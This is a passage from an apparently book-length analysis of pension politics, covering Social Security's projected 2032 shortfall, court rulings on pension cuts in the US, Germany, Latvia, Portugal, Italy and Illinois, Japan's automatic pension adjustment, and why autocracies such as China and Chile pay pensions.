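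Sweden's formula can reduce pensions in cash. If the scheme's liabilities exceed its assets, yearly increases shrink automatically, and they can turn negative. Pensions fell by 3.0 percent in 2010, 4.3 percent in 2011 and 2.7 percent in 2014. The cuts also reached people born before 1938, whom the reform had exempted from the new way of calculating pensions. But politicians didn't simply let the formula run. They spread the first reduction over several years and cut retirees' income tax. (Japan also has an automatic adjustment, and judges in some countries have overturned limits on indexation.)

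France's plan for 2027 shows that retirees do sometimes notice. The government wanted to raise pensions below roughly 1,200 euros a month by the full rate of inflation, probably 1.8 percent, freeze those above about 2,000 euros, and give those in between perhaps half the increase. Compared with full indexation, someone receiving 2,500 euros a month would lose 45 euros a month, and someone receiving 1,500 euros would lose 13.50 euros. According to MoneyVox's *Retraites : désindexation ou suppression de l'abattement, l'actuel bras de fer du Parlement* (2026), the plan would have saved 5.4 billion euros, but the Senate removed it. Negotiators from the two chambers then failed to agree on the social security budget (Cordier, *Les parlementaires échouent à trouver un compromis sur le budget*, 2026). The lower house is due to take up the budget again from December 7, so the freeze could still return.

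### The American deadline

Without a new law, every American retiree's Social Security pension will fall in late 2032. The program has spent more than it takes in every year since 2021, and it covers the difference from a trust fund, a reserve of government bonds that grew large after the changes of 1983. The Social Security Trustees project that the retirement fund will run out in 2032, when income will cover only 78 percent of benefits. The Fiscal Times' *Social Security Trust Fund Depletion Date Moved Up to 2032* (2026) puts the date in the fourth quarter, one quarter earlier than in the 2025 forecast. Forecasts of a 17 percent cut in 2034 assume that Congress will let the retirement fund draw on the separate disability fund.

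The average retired worker's pension is $2,079 a month (Miller 2026, *AARP Social Security Trustees Report Survey*), so a 22 percent cut would take about $457. Unlike reforms that grandfather current retirees, such a cut would take the same share from a 90-year-old widow as from someone who had retired the month before.

Congress helped bring the date closer with the tax law of July 2025. The law gave people over 65 an extra deduction for a few years and included permanent tax cuts, both of which reduced what the funds collect from taxing benefits. Lower forecasts of births and immigration also worsened the outlook, and the change in expected births had the largest negative effect over the long run.

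If Congress waits until the last moment, it can't close the gap by cutting only future retirees' pensions. Suppose one recipient in 20 is new each year. Paying new retirees nothing would save only about 5 percent of the program's spending in the first year, far short of the 22 percent needed. Congress could also raise taxes, borrow, or take something from people who have already retired. In 1983, with the fund almost empty, it raised taxes and took a little from retirees.

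Miller found that 67 percent of American adults, including 58 percent of those under 50, said they would be less likely to vote for a member of Congress who let the cut happen. AARP, which ran the survey, campaigns against such cuts, and people may not vote as they predict. Only 23 percent knew that the program could still make partial payments after its reserves ran out, so some may have thought payments would stop entirely.

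If Congress lets the full cut go ahead, retirees' political protection was much weaker than the past forty years suggest. Preventing the cut would be consistent with those years, but it would be less informative about why retirees are protected, because younger voters dislike the cut too. The money is forecast to run out in the same quarter as a presidential election, while the senators elected in November 2026 are still in office.

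## Can courts stop a majority from cutting pensions?

Courts in several countries have blocked pension cuts. But they usually object to how a government made the cut, so it can still try a milder or better-prepared one. If Social Security pensions fall by 22 percent in 2032, American retirees probably couldn't restore them by suing, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1960 that workers don't own their benefits.

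### Grounds for a lawsuit

| Ground | The retiree's argument | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The pension belongs to me, as savings would | Germany, 1980 |
| Contract | The government agreed to this pension when I took the job | Illinois, 2015 |
| Legitimate expectations | I planned around the old rules and got no fair warning | Latvia, 2009 |
| Equality | People like me are carrying a burden that everyone should share | Portugal, 2013 |
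| Guaranteed minimum | Nobody can live decently on this amount | Latvia, 2020 |

All of these except contract have a counterpart in a research note by the Court of Justice of the European Union on how national courts review pension cuts. Judges often combine them with a proportionality test. They ask whether the cut serves a real public purpose, whether a milder measure would have worked, and whether the public gains more than retirees lose.

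### Nestor's pension

Ephram Nestor moved from Bulgaria to the United States in 1913. He and his employers paid Social Security tax from 1936 to 1955, when he qualified for a pension of $55.60 a month. In 1956 the government deported him for having belonged to the Communist Party from 1933 to 1939, when membership was legal. A 1954 law took away the pensions of people deported for this reason. His wife stayed in the country and kept her benefits.

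Nestor won in a lower court but lost in the US Supreme Court by five votes to four, according to the legal archive Oyez. Justice John Harlan, writing for the majority, rejected the idea that Nestor had an "accrued property right". He thought a Social Security pension differed from an annuity bought from an insurer because the pension depends on a worker's earnings record rather than on the tax paid. He added that Congress needed flexibility and had reserved the right in 1935 to change any part of the program.

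Harlan did bar Congress from making cuts that are "patently arbitrary" and "utterly lacking in rational justification". But he thought Congress could reasonably stop paying people who would spend the money abroad, and he considered it irrelevant that citizens who retired abroad kept their pensions. A law that cut everyone's pension by the same share to keep the program solvent would easily pass this test.

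Justice Hugo Black, who dissented, accepted that Congress could close the program to new people and stop adding to what it owed existing contributors, but he thought Congress could not take away benefits they had already paid for. People who pay premiums, he wrote, think they are buying insurance, not "flexibility and boldness".

### Property that parliament can reshape

In February 1980, by contrast, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that an insured worker's claim to a state pension is property under Article 14 of the constitution. The case arose from a law that divided pension rights between divorcing spouses. The judges accepted the division in principle but required exceptions for some cases of hardship, so from the start they treated pensions as property that parliament could reshape within limits. The court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 26 May 2020* (2020) makes clear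 that Article 14 also protects the spouse who receives a share.

The German Federal Constitutional Court does not treat every pension as property. A case report in the legal database Lexploria describes a 1998 decision that survivors' pensions fall outside Article 14 because they are only a prospect that depends on other conditions. In *Reduction of pension claims of expellees and refugees under Foreign Pensions Act*, the court also upheld a retroactive cap on pension credits for work that expellees and refugees had done abroad. The cap was 25 earnings points, equivalent to 25 years at the average wage.

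The American and German rules differ mainly in who has to make the case. An American retiree has to show that a cut has no rational basis, while the German government has to justify cutting a pension that the retiree owns.

### Cuts that judges rejected

In June 2009, with output almost a fifth lower than a year before, Latvia's parliament cut old-age pensions until the end of 2012, by 70 percent for pensioners with jobs and by 10 percent for the rest. The law took effect two weeks later. A pensioner entitled to 200 lats a month would get 180 without a job and 60 with one, so taking a job that paid 100 lats a month would leave them 20 lats worse off.

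The Latvian Constitutional Court (2009) agreed that the crisis could justify lowering pensions temporarily. But it found that parliament had not properly examined any alternatives and had cut the smallest pensions by the same percentage as the largest. Working pensioners also had to give a month's notice to leave a job, so they couldn't quit in time to avoid the larger cut for those who kept working. The judges ruled that the law violated the right to social security and the protection of legitimate expectations. They added that a temporary cut would have needed a promise of repayment, which would have made it similar to a forced loan.

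Ministers had argued that the cuts were part of their commitments to foreign lenders. The judges found no evidence that the lenders had insisted on these particular savings, and ruled that an agreement ministers had signed themselves could not justify restricting a constitutional right. They also noted that the 88 million lats the law was meant to save in 2009 would pay for about 13 months of a new parental benefit, which parliament had introduced without raising contributions.

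The court voided the cuts from the day parliament passed them. It ordered the government to resume full payments by March 2010 and repay everyone by July 2015. Prime Minister Valdis Dombrovskis objected that "we will just go bankrupt if we observe all legal norms", as Baltic Reports quoted him, but he promised to comply. The ruling put a 7.5 billion euro bailout in doubt, according to DW's *No pension cuts* (2009). The lenders eventually let Latvia restore the pensions without making other cuts, according to Baltic Reports' *Latvia, lenders agree on pension payments*.

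Portugal's judges objected to pension cuts mainly on grounds of equality. Portuguese public employees and pensioners normally receive 14 monthly payments a year, including one for vacation and one for Christmas. The 2012 budget suspended both of these for many of them. *Austerity measures under judicial scrutiny*, a 2015 review of the case law, explains that the judges objected because people with high incomes from other sources made no comparable sacrifice. But they let the cuts stand for 2012, since the budget year was well under way and Portugal needed its bailout loans.

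In 2013 the government suspended only the holiday payment. Pensioners who lost all of it lost about 7 percent of their annual pension. The court rejected this too. JURIST's *Portugal court finds provisions of 2013 budget unconstitutional* (2013) reports that the court struck down four of nine disputed measures, costing the government about 1.5 billion euros. The European University Institute's *Constitutional Change Through Euro Crisis Law* (2019) recounts that the finance minister, Vítor Gaspar, resigned that July and said the court's rulings had damaged his credibility.

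The government then tried to cut former civil servants' pensions above 600 euros a month by around 10 percent. All 13 judges rejected the plan in December 2013 as a breach of trust, according to Agence Europe's *New cut in austerity programme* (2013). Ministers then extended a special levy on pensions to more retirees, including some whom the ruling had protected. The Portuguese Constitutional Court (2014) records that the government did this expressly to make up for the December ruling.

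In December 2011, Italy's government canceled the 2012 and 2013 inflation increases on pensions above three times the minimum, or about 1,217 euros a month after tax, but did not reduce anyone's monthly payment. A government lawyer put the savings at 5 billion euros, according to The Local's *Italy may owe pensioners €5 billion* (2015).

The Italian Constitutional Court's *Judgment No. 70 Year 2015* (2015) struck down a pension freeze because the government had justified it only with a vague reference to the financial situation. The Italian constitution requires pensions to be adequate, and judges regard them as deferred pay that should reflect a person's work. In 2010 the court had accepted a one-year freeze on pensions above eight times the minimum, but warned parliament against repeating such measures. The freeze it struck down in 2015 had lasted longer and affected much smaller pensions.

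Within weeks the government issued a decree that restored 40 percent of the missed increase to retirees just above the threshold, 20 or 10 percent to those with larger pensions, and nothing to those above six times the minimum. The Parliamentary Budget Office calculated in *Focus paper no. 4* (2015) that this repaid about 12 percent of what retirees had lost. The Italian Constitutional Court had rejected the original cut, but in *Judgment No. 250 Year 2017* (2017) it accepted the decree, which kept most of that cut, because the government had now supplied figures and protected smaller pensions.

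Illinois offers much stronger protection, but only to public employees. The Heritage Foundation's *Illinois Pension Reform* quotes the state's constitution, which makes membership in a public pension scheme "an enforceable contractual relationship" and forbids the state to reduce the benefits. In 2013 legislators cut the pensions of state workers and teachers who had joined before 2011, partly through smaller yearly increases. The state argued that its financial emergency allowed it to override the constitution.

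The Illinois Supreme Court unanimously voided the state's entire pension reform law in *In re Pension Reform Litigation* (2015). Skeel (2015), in *Pension Protection in the Illinois Supreme Court*, was surprised that the justices suggested the state could never reduce these pensions, however bad its finances. The court later also rejected Chicago's pension law, according to Madiar (2016), in *Illinois Public Pensions*. Since 2018 Illinois has instead offered some workers a lump sum if they agree to smaller yearly pension increases. A shop assistant in Illinois who relies on Social Security has no such right to refuse a cut.

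### The European human rights test

Europeans who lose in their own country's courts can often go to the European Court of Human Rights, which enforces a right to the "peaceful enjoyment" of possessions. The court generally treats a pension as a possession once national law gives someone a right to it, though the court does not require countries to provide pensions. A cut must have a basis in law, serve the public interest and not place an excessive burden on the person whose pension is cut.

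The European Court of Human Rights gives national parliaments wide freedom on pensions unless a decision clearly has no reasonable justification. It is stricter when a few people lose their entire pension. Kjartan Ásmundsson, an Icelandic seaman, won his case in 2004 after a rule change ended his disability pension. Of the 689 people receiving such pensions, only 54 lost them entirely, while most kept theirs in full.

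The Italian freeze spread a smaller loss over millions of people. After the partial refund, 10,059 Italians complained to the European Court of Human Rights and lost, according to ECHRCaseLaw's *Readjustment of certain old-age pensions did not breach Convention rights*. The court's *Aielli and Others v. Italy* explains that the decree favored people with lower pensions and that the Italian court's 2015 ruling had risked pushing the budget deficit above 3 percent of GDP.

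### What retirees gain from judges

The prospect of a lawsuit doesn't always stop a government from trying to cut pensions. Latvia's parliament passed its bill even though the attached notes warned that it might be unconstitutional. Courts may have more influence on the next attempt. Italy's second decree treated small pensions better than its first. A government that wants to avoid a lawsuit also has one more reason to phase in reforms slowly.

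Judges can also require a minimum benefit for the poorest. Latvia's Constitutional Court later struck down a state benefit that paid some old people only 64.03 euros a month, according to Pension Policy International's *Constitutional Court rules benefits for pensioners are inappropriate in Latvia*. Such a minimum protects people whom property law may not help, because someone with no contribution record has little to claim as property.

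Young workers gain much less from these rulings, which mostly protected people who were already drawing a pension or had joined a scheme. Illinois had already given lower benefits to workers who joined from 2011 onward, and the 2015 ruling left those in place.

A large enough majority can also change the constitution. Germany's parliament can do so with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. In Illinois, three-fifths of each legislative chamber can propose an amendment, which voters must then approve. Constitutional protection therefore makes cuts harder for a narrow majority but can't stop a large and determined one.

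### Do judges lead the public or follow it?

Latvian and Portuguese judges ruled against elected governments during severe crises, when a bailout was at stake. This suggests that courts can protect pensions even when the government wants to cut them. Rules on who may sue also help protect pensions. In Portugal, a tenth of the members of parliament can ask the Constitutional Court to review a law, so politicians who lose a vote on a law can still challenge it.

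But the retirees who won these cases also had many allies. Magone (2009) reports in *Constitutional Court overrules government on pensions* that more than 9,000 Latvian pensioners lodged complaints before the court asked people to stop. Portugal's president, Aníbal Cavaco Silva, asked the court to review the 2013 budget even though he came from the main governing party. Illinois voters approved the pension clause in 1970, as Fitzgerald notes in a law journal, and they also elect the state's justices. Judges also depend on governments to pay the pensions they uphold. Dombrovskis might have found it harder to defy the court because so many voters were on its side.

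Cases about unpopular pensioners are a better test, because public sympathy can't explain a victory. Nestor, a foreigner and former Communist at the height of the Cold War, lost by a single vote.

The German court has been more willing to protect such people. East Germany had given supplementary pensions to academics, state officials and other favored groups, and after reunification the government provisionally limited many of these retirees to 2,700 marks a month in total. In a case about that limit, the Federal Constitutional Court (1999) voided a provision for violating the right to property. Many Germans probably had little sympathy for people whom a dictatorship had favored, so the ruling is some evidence that a legal right can protect pensioners when public opinion would not.

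## What has extreme aging done to pensions in Japan?

In 2004 Japan's parliament capped the contributions that workers pay, and pensions have since begun to shrink relative to wages. This happened in the country where we would most expect old people to vote themselves bigger pensions, since 29.6 percent of the population is 65 or older. That is the highest share of any country with more than 40 million people, according to The Straits Times' *Japan's elderly population makes up record 29%, highest among other nations* (2026). Politicians have been much slower to reduce the cash that existing retirees receive, so most of the loss will fall on people who retire later.

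### Two pensions and an old electorate

Everyone of working age in Japan belongs to the National Pension, which pays a flat basic pension of about 69,000 yen a month to people with a full contribution record. Employees also earn a second pension based on their wages. Retirees with both get an average of about 151,000 yen a month, according to the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *Outline of 2024 Actuarial Valuation, Reform Options, and Pension Distribution Projections*. Employees and their employers each pay 9.15 percent of wages for the two pensions together, while self-employed people pay a flat amount of about 17,500 yen a month. An employee's dependent spouse earns the basic pension without contributing.

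Japan had 36.24 million people aged 65 and over in September 2026. About a quarter of people that age still work. They held 9.43 million jobs in 2025, or 13.8 percent of all employment, according to Xinhua's *Proportion of people aged 65 or older in Japan hits record high* (2026).

Old people make up about 35 percent of Japan's electorate. This estimate assumes about 103.5 million eligible voters in February 2026, as figures in Jiji Press' *Record 27.01 M. People Vote Early in Japan General Election* (2026) imply. The median age of potential voters is probably about 56, judging by projections for 2020 and 2030 in Sanderson and Scherbov's *A Near Electoral Majority of Pensioners* (2007). That is about nine years below the pension age of 65, compared with about two decades in the United States or Spain around 2000.

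Turnout rises with age until people reach their seventies, then drops sharply. The table gives national figures from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *国政選挙における年齢別の投票率の状況*, which is based on a sample of 188 polling districts.

| Age | Lower house, October 2024 | Upper house, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 20–24 | 31.0% | 42.6% |
| 40–44 | 50.9% | 57.1% |
| 65–69 | 69.8% | 69.9% |
| 80 and over | 48.8% | 45.7% |
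| All voters | 53.9% | 58.5% |

If we apply these rates to the current population, people over 65 cast about 40 percent of the votes in 2024 and 36 percent in 2025. Their share of the vote is therefore only slightly larger than their numbers would suggest, mainly because more than a third of them are over 80, and people that old often don't vote.

In Tokyo, turnout in the lower house election of February 2026 was still much lower among the young, at 40 percent for people aged 21 to 24 compared with 71 percent for those aged 65 to 69, according to the Tokyo Metropolitan Election Commission's *令和8年２月８日執行衆議院議員選挙 調査結果の概要*. Nationally, turnout among people in their twenties fell from 67 percent in 1967 to 35 percent in 2024, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

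### The reform of 2004

Before 2004, the government worked out every five years what workers would have to pay to keep pensions at their current level. The population kept aging faster than expected, so each review tended to bring higher contributions, lower benefits or both. In the 2004 reform, parliament instead fixed the scheme's income and let pensions adjust to it.

Japan began by capping contributions. The rate for employees rose by 0.354 points a year, from 13.58 percent of pay to 18.3 percent in 2017, and has stayed there. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare says the cap was a response to young people's fear that contributions would rise without end.

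The government also agreed to pay half the cost of the basic pension from taxes, up from a third. It reached that share in 2009 and later raised the consumption tax to cover it. Retirees pay that tax too, so they help fund their own pensions.

Japan also had a pension reserve of 291 trillion yen in March 2024, or about five years of pension payments. It plans to draw the reserve down over roughly a century until one year's worth of payments remains.

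An automatic adjustment then fits pensions to the available money. Normally, new retirees' pensions rise with wages, and existing pensions rise with prices. Under the adjustment, the government subtracts both the percentage fall in the number of contributors and a fixed allowance for longer lives from each year's increase. If wages rise by 2 percent and the adjustment is 1 percent, new pensions rise by 1 percent. The government repeats this every year until it expects the scheme to balance over about 100 years.

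Finally, the law sets a minimum replacement rate of 50 percent. Officials calculate this rate for a husband who earned the average wage for 40 years and a wife who was his dependent throughout, dividing both spouses' pensions by the average working man's take-home pay. In 2024 this couple would have received 226,000 yen a month, or 61.2 percent of that pay. A single man with the same career would have received about 159,000 yen, or 43 percent.

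The 50 percent floor requires the government to respond only if a review predicts that the replacement rate will fall below it within five years. The government must then consider ending the adjustment and reexamine both contributions and benefits. A forecast of 45 percent in 2050 would not trigger this.

### How deflation blocked the adjustment

The adjustment can cancel a pension increase, but it can't reduce the cash amount. Suppose a retiree gets 100,000 yen a month and this year's adjustment is 1 percent. The table shows what happens if wages and prices change by the same percentage.

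| Change in wages and prices | Pension without adjustment | Pension with adjustment | Adjustment left unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2% | 102,000 | 101,000 | None |
| +0.4% | 100,400 | 100,000 | 0.6 points |
| −1% | 99,000 | 99,000 | 1 point |

With falling prices, the retiree's pension falls too, but it buys as much as before and the scheme saves nothing extra.

The delay was longer because the government had kept pensions unchanged from 2000 to 2002 even though prices had fallen. A pension that should have fallen to 98,000 yen under the rules, for example, would have stayed at 100,000. The 2004 reform allowed the adjustment to start only after rising wages and prices had closed this gap, and deflation kept it open. In 2012 parliament decided to remove the excess over three years, and the first adjustment took place in April 2015.

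Meanwhile, wages fell faster than prices. New basic pensions followed prices, so they rose relative to wages even though the reform was meant to lower them. People who retired in those years did better than planned, and later retirees now face a longer adjustment.

A 2016 law lets the government carry forward the unused part of the adjustment. In the second row of the table, the unused part would add 0.6 points to the adjustment once wages and prices rose fast enough. The same law made pensions follow wages when wages lag behind prices, but it kept the rule that the adjustment cannot cut pensions in cash terms.

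The government has used the adjustment in fiscal 2015, 2019, 2020, 2023, 2024 and 2025, according to the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare. In 2025 it raised pensions by 1.9 percent after prices rose 2.7 percent, as Jiji Press' *Japan to Raise Public Pension Benefits by 1.9 Pct in FY 2025* (2025) reports. Inflation has thus allowed the government to reduce the purchasing power of existing pensions, which deflation had protected.

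### What the 2024 review predicts

The government's 2024 review projected the couple's replacement rate in four economic scenarios:

| Scenario | Real wage growth per year | Basic pensions | Earnings-related pension | Total | Adjustment ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual, 2024 | – | 36.2% | 25.0% | 61.2% | – |
| High growth | 2.0% | 31.9% | 25.0% | 56.9% | 2039 |
| Sustained growth | 1.5% | 32.6% | 25.0% | 57.6% | 2037 |
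| Past 30-year trends | 0.5% | 25.5% | 24.9% | 50.4% | 2057 |
| No growth per person | 0.1% | – | – | 33–37% after 2059 | Reserve runs out |

In the scenario based on past trends, the basic pension would fall 30 percent relative to wages, while the earnings-related pension would hardly change. A couple's two basic pensions would buy 20 percent less than in 2024. This would most hurt people with little or no earnings-related pension, such as the self-employed.

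The same scenario keeps the replacement rate barely above the 50 percent floor, and it assumes that women will eventually have 1.36 children each. In 2024 the figure was 1.15. If it settles at 1.13, the replacement rate falls to 46.8 percent. Immigration, however, has been higher than the review assumed. Net arrivals of foreigners reached 342,000 in 2024, compared with an assumed 164,000 a year. With 250,000 a year, the replacement rate would be 52 percent.

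The outlook has improved since 2019, when a similar scenario gave 44.5 percent. More women and older people now pay contributions, and the reserve has earned more than expected. In *Evaluation of the 2024 Actuarial Valuation*, the economist Wataru Suzuki calculates that these developments explain only about 60 percent of the improvement, and he attributes the rest to optimistic assumptions about investment returns and foreign workers. He also doubts that governments will carry out the adjustment as planned until 2057. His doubt is reasonable given the delay before 2015, although deflation as well as politics caused that delay.

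### The law of 2025

Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba's government had no majority in the lower house in 2025, which slowed its pension bill (The Japan Times, 2025). The government submitted the bill on May 16, and parliament passed it on June 13 (Bae, 2026, *The 2025 Reform of Japan's Pension System*). Between those dates, the ruling parties and the main opposition party agreed to add a plan to rescue the basic pension (The Japan Times, 2025).

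If the next review, due in 2029, predicts a decline in the basic pension, the government is to end the adjustment of both pensions at the same time. The earnings-related pension would then shrink for longer, and the basic pension would shrink less. In a weak economy, the couple's replacement rate would end up at 56.3 percent instead of 51.8 percent, according to the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *Overview of Pension System Revision*.

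Most male employees aged 62 or younger in 2025, and most female employees aged 66 or younger, would gain from this over their lifetimes. Older employees would tend to lose, but the government has promised in the law to reduce their losses. The rescue would also need more tax money, which the government has yet to find.

Other parts of the law have firmer dates:

| Change | Start | Main gainers | Main losers |
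|---|---|---|---|
| Pensioners can earn more before losing part of their earnings-related pension | April 2026 | About 200,000 older workers | Future recipients of earnings-related pensions, slightly |
| More part-time workers join the employees' scheme | In stages, October 2027 to October 2035 | Workers who had only a basic pension | Their employers, who must contribute |
| Higher limit on the wages that count for contributions | In stages, September 2027 to September 2029 | The scheme, and high earners once they retire | High earners while they work |
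| Survivors' pensions become equal for men and women | From April 2028, over 20 years for women | Men widowed before 55 | Younger women without children |

Under the new rules, some part-time workers would pay more now and receive a larger pension later. A dependent wife earning 1.06 million yen a year, who now pays nothing, would pay 8,100 yen a month toward her pension and 4,400 yen for health insurance. After 20 years, her pension would be 8,800 yen a month larger. Ignoring interest, she would need about 18 years of retirement to recover her pension contributions. From October 2026, workers newly covered by the expansion can pay less for their first three years.

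Parliament also exempted many of the people who would have lost the most under the new survivors' pension rules. A childless woman widowed at 45 gets a pension for life under the old rules, but will usually get it for five years under the new ones. Women who already receive the pension will keep it, and the old rules will still apply to women who will be 40 or older in fiscal 2028.

### Is Japan a "silver democracy"?

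Japan's pension spending fell from 14.2 percent of national income in 2013 to 13.6 percent in 2022, while the number of pensioners hardly changed. One reason is that Japan has been raising the age for the earnings-related pension from 60 to 65. Workers' contribution rate has not risen since 2017 either, although the electorate has continued to age. This record does not fit well with the term "silver democracy," which critics of Japanese politics use for a system in which politicians serve the old because older voters dominate elections.

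Critics have a better argument against the rule that pensions can't be cut in cash terms. In the review's no-growth scenario, low inflation leaves much of the adjustment unused for decades. Existing pensions stay high, the National Pension's reserve runs out in 2059, and the replacement rate then drops to between 33 and 37 percent. If the government could cut pensions in cash terms, the rate would settle at 45.3 percent. Protecting earlier retirees would therefore cost later ones about a fifth of their pensions or more.

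Retirees also did well compared with workers for a long time. According to the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, fiscal 2023 was the first year since the pension revision of 2000 in which real wages grew faster than pensions already being paid. But deflation partly explains this, and governments in many countries avoid cutting existing pensions even where the electorate is much younger.

Restraint on pensions could mean that the old get their money in other ways. Jiji Press' *Japan FY ’24 Social Security Benefits Up 2 Pct* (2026) reports that Japan spent 138.3 trillion yen on pensions, medical care, elderly care and related benefits in fiscal 2024. Pensions had cost about 56 trillion yen two years earlier, so well over half of the total goes to the other benefits. Most people over 75 have long paid only 10 percent of their medical bills, while working-age adults pay 30 percent. But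 old people would need more medical care even if they couldn't vote, so high spending on their health is weak evidence of political power.

Parliament has recently raised some of these charges. From March 2027, patients will pay an extra fee for about 1,100 prescription drugs that resemble over-the-counter ones. Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Health Insurance System Reform* (2026) lists exemptions for children and patients with intractable diseases, but none for the old.

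Old people's share of the votes is only slightly larger than their share of the electorate, so low turnout among the young matters less than critics suggest. The young don't always lose elections, either. A Yomiuri Shimbun poll taken after the Liberal Democratic Party's landslide in February 2026 found that 63 percent of people aged 18 to 39 welcomed the result, compared with 55 percent of all adults (The Star, *Young voters and men more satisfied with Japan’s Lower House Election results*, 2026). The poll doesn't show what either group wanted for pensions.

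Older people in Japan seem to have been better at keeping the pensions they had than at winning larger ones. Similarly, across rich countries, aging raises total pension spending more reliably than it raises the size of each pension.

### The majority that was forecast

In 2007 Sanderson and Scherbov warned that pensioners would become almost half of Japan's potential voters. They projected that people aged 65 and over would make up 34.1 percent of potential voters in 2020, 36.6 percent in 2030 and 46.4 percent in 2050. A straight line between the 2020 and 2030 figures gives 35.6 percent for 2026, close to the actual 35 percent. Japan has since lowered its voting age from 20 to 18, a change Sanderson and Scherbov had expected to make little difference.

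The forecast was accurate partly because nearly everyone who can vote today had already been born when it was made. Two of its assumptions were wrong, with opposite effects on the share of old voters. Sanderson and Scherbov assumed that life expectancy would be about 86 by 2025, but it is about 84. They also assumed 1.4 children per woman, which was too high. Children born after their article appeared are only now reaching voting age, so the shortage of births will mainly affect future elections.

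Sanderson and Scherbov proposed raising the pension age by a month each year, which would reduce the pensioners' share in 2050 to 40.2 percent. If parents could also vote on behalf of their children, it would fall to 34.5 percent. Japan has done neither, and its normal pension age is still 65.

Pensioners have not used their growing share of the vote to raise the cap on contributions. One possible reason is that, as Sanderson and Scherbov projected, longer lives will keep the median voter's remaining life expectancy from changing more than modestly by 2050. A 56-year-old who may live another 30 years has a strong interest in a pension scheme that lasts, even if each payment is smaller.

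## Why do governments that face no free elections pay pensions?

China's rulers don't have to win elections, yet they pay pensions to more than 300 million people. Competition for old people's votes can't explain this. On average, governments without free elections seem to spend about as much on pensions as similarly wealthy democracies with similarly old populations. But they tend to spend it on fewer people, often those whose loyalty they need or whose protests they fear.

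### Do democracies spend more?

*Social Security and Democracy* (Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin, 2002) compared 90 countries between 1960 and 1990. It used a democracy index that runs from 0 (none) to 1 (full), based largely on whether a country chose its leaders in competitive elections. The table shows how much more a full democracy spent on pensions than a country with no democracy.

| Held constant | Difference, points of GDP (standard error) |
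|---|---|
| Nothing | +3.71 (0.58) |
| Income per person | +0.86 (0.68) |
| Income per person and share of people over 65 | −0.86 (0.42) |

The first gap is very large relative to the average country's pension spending, which was 2.2 percent of GDP. But democracies were also richer and had older populations. They spent slightly less than nondemocracies with similar incomes and age profiles.

Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin (2003), in *Do Democracies Have Different Public Policies than Nondemocracies?*, repeated the test on 110 countries and also accounted for population size, farming's share of the economy, communist rule and British legal origins. The difference shrank to −0.08 points, with a standard error of 0.44. This rules out a gap like the first one in the table, but democracies could still spend almost a point more or less than nondemocracies.

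Democracies and nondemocracies differed much more in how they treated political rivals. Nondemocracies were more likely to use torture and the death penalty, allowed fewer civil liberties, and spent about 3.4 percent of GDP more on the military.

If old people got pensions mainly by voting, a larger old population should raise pension spending more in democracies than in other countries. Mulligan and colleagues found almost no such difference. This is evidence against theories in which the median voter sets the pension, but it doesn't show that votes are irrelevant in democracies. Elected politicians may respond to old voters while dictators pay pensions for other reasons.

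Countries that changed regime show a similar pattern. From the mid-1960s to 1990, pension spending rose by 6.2 percent of GDP in both Spain and Italy. Italy was a democracy throughout, while Spain was a dictatorship until Franco died in 1975. Spanish spending grew at much the same pace before and after his death. Greece fits the voting theories better, since spending hardly grew under the military government of 1967 to 1974 and rose quickly from about 1979.

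These figures leave out military pensions and apparently many civil servants' pensions. That is a serious gap, because soldiers and officials are the people a dictator most needs to keep happy.

### A promise to supporters

A ruler can buy loyalty with cash, but supporters know that the payments may stop once the danger has passed. Knutsen and Rasmussen (2017) argue in *The Autocratic Welfare State* that a pension program makes the promise of future payments more credible.

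Suppose a ruler wants the support of a 45-year-old railway official. A bonus this year gives the official little reason to stay loyal next year. A pension that starts at age 60 gives the official a reason to want the government to survive for decades, since a new government might not pay it. The ruler could cancel the pension, but that would be dangerous because it would anger every official at once and give them a common cause. Officials can therefore believe the promise even if no court would enforce it.

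Knutsen and Rasmussen tested this using data from 140 countries, going back to the 1880s. Autocracies were as likely as democracies to have old-age pensions, but their programs were less universal. Autocratic governments with pensions were also less likely to collapse. It is hard to be sure that pensions caused this, because a secure government is also better able to set up a program that takes decades to mature.

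Grünewald (2022), in *Power consolidation with welfare designs?*, found that nondemocracies introducing their first pensions were more likely to choose social insurance, which ties benefits to a person's job and contributions. This design lets a government favor the groups it depends on and give them a stake in its survival, much as Bismarck hoped to do with German workers.

Chile shows how carefully a dictator may treat such groups. In 1981 General Augusto Pinochet's government replaced the pay-as-you-go pension for civilians with individual savings accounts, but the armed forces and the police kept their old pensions.

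Not all the evidence supports an explanation based on key supporters. Angelo Panaro found in a 2025 study, described in Aytekin's *Authoritarian Welfare States* (2026), that the size of a ruler's coalition did not systematically predict social spending in autocracies. Left-wing ideology predicted it best, though few autocracies are purely left-wing. In the 110-country comparison, communist governments also spent about 0.8 percent of GDP more on pensions than otherwise similar countries. Long Zheng, by contrast, argued in 2024 that single-party governments spend more because they need the support of more groups. Communist governments are usually both left-wing and single-party, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

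### Equal budgets, unequal coverage

Two governments can spend the same share of GDP on pensions and treat most old people very differently. Suppose 6 percent of the people in each of two countries are old. One country pays a quarter of them a pension equal to its GDP per person, and the other pays three-quarters of them a pension equal to a third of its GDP per person. Both spend 1.5 percent of GDP, but the first leaves three-quarters of its old people without a pension, while the second leaves out only a quarter.

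Countries' first pension programs roughly followed this pattern, with democracies covering significantly more people and nondemocracies paying significantly more generous benefits. Comparing total spending can therefore miss the main difference between the two.

China now covers most of its old people but pays them very unequally. These are approximate figures for 2023:

| Scheme | Recipients | Average pension per month | Cost, % of GDP |
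|---|---|---|---|
| Urban employees, including officials | 142 million | 3,700 yuan | 5 |
| Residents, mostly rural | 173 million | 220 yuan | 0.4 |

Pensions also differ within the first row. Retired officials and other public employees, such as teachers, get around 6,000 yuan a month, while company retirees get a little over 3,000. An official's pension is about 27 times the average pension in the residents' scheme. Even the rural poor who qualify for means-tested aid have a guaranteed income almost three times that average.

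Until 2015 most Chinese officials paid no pension contributions, which many other workers resented. The government then made them contribute, but it also raised their pay and gave them a compulsory second pension. This removed an obvious privilege at little cost to the officials.

### How workers' protests spread pensions in China

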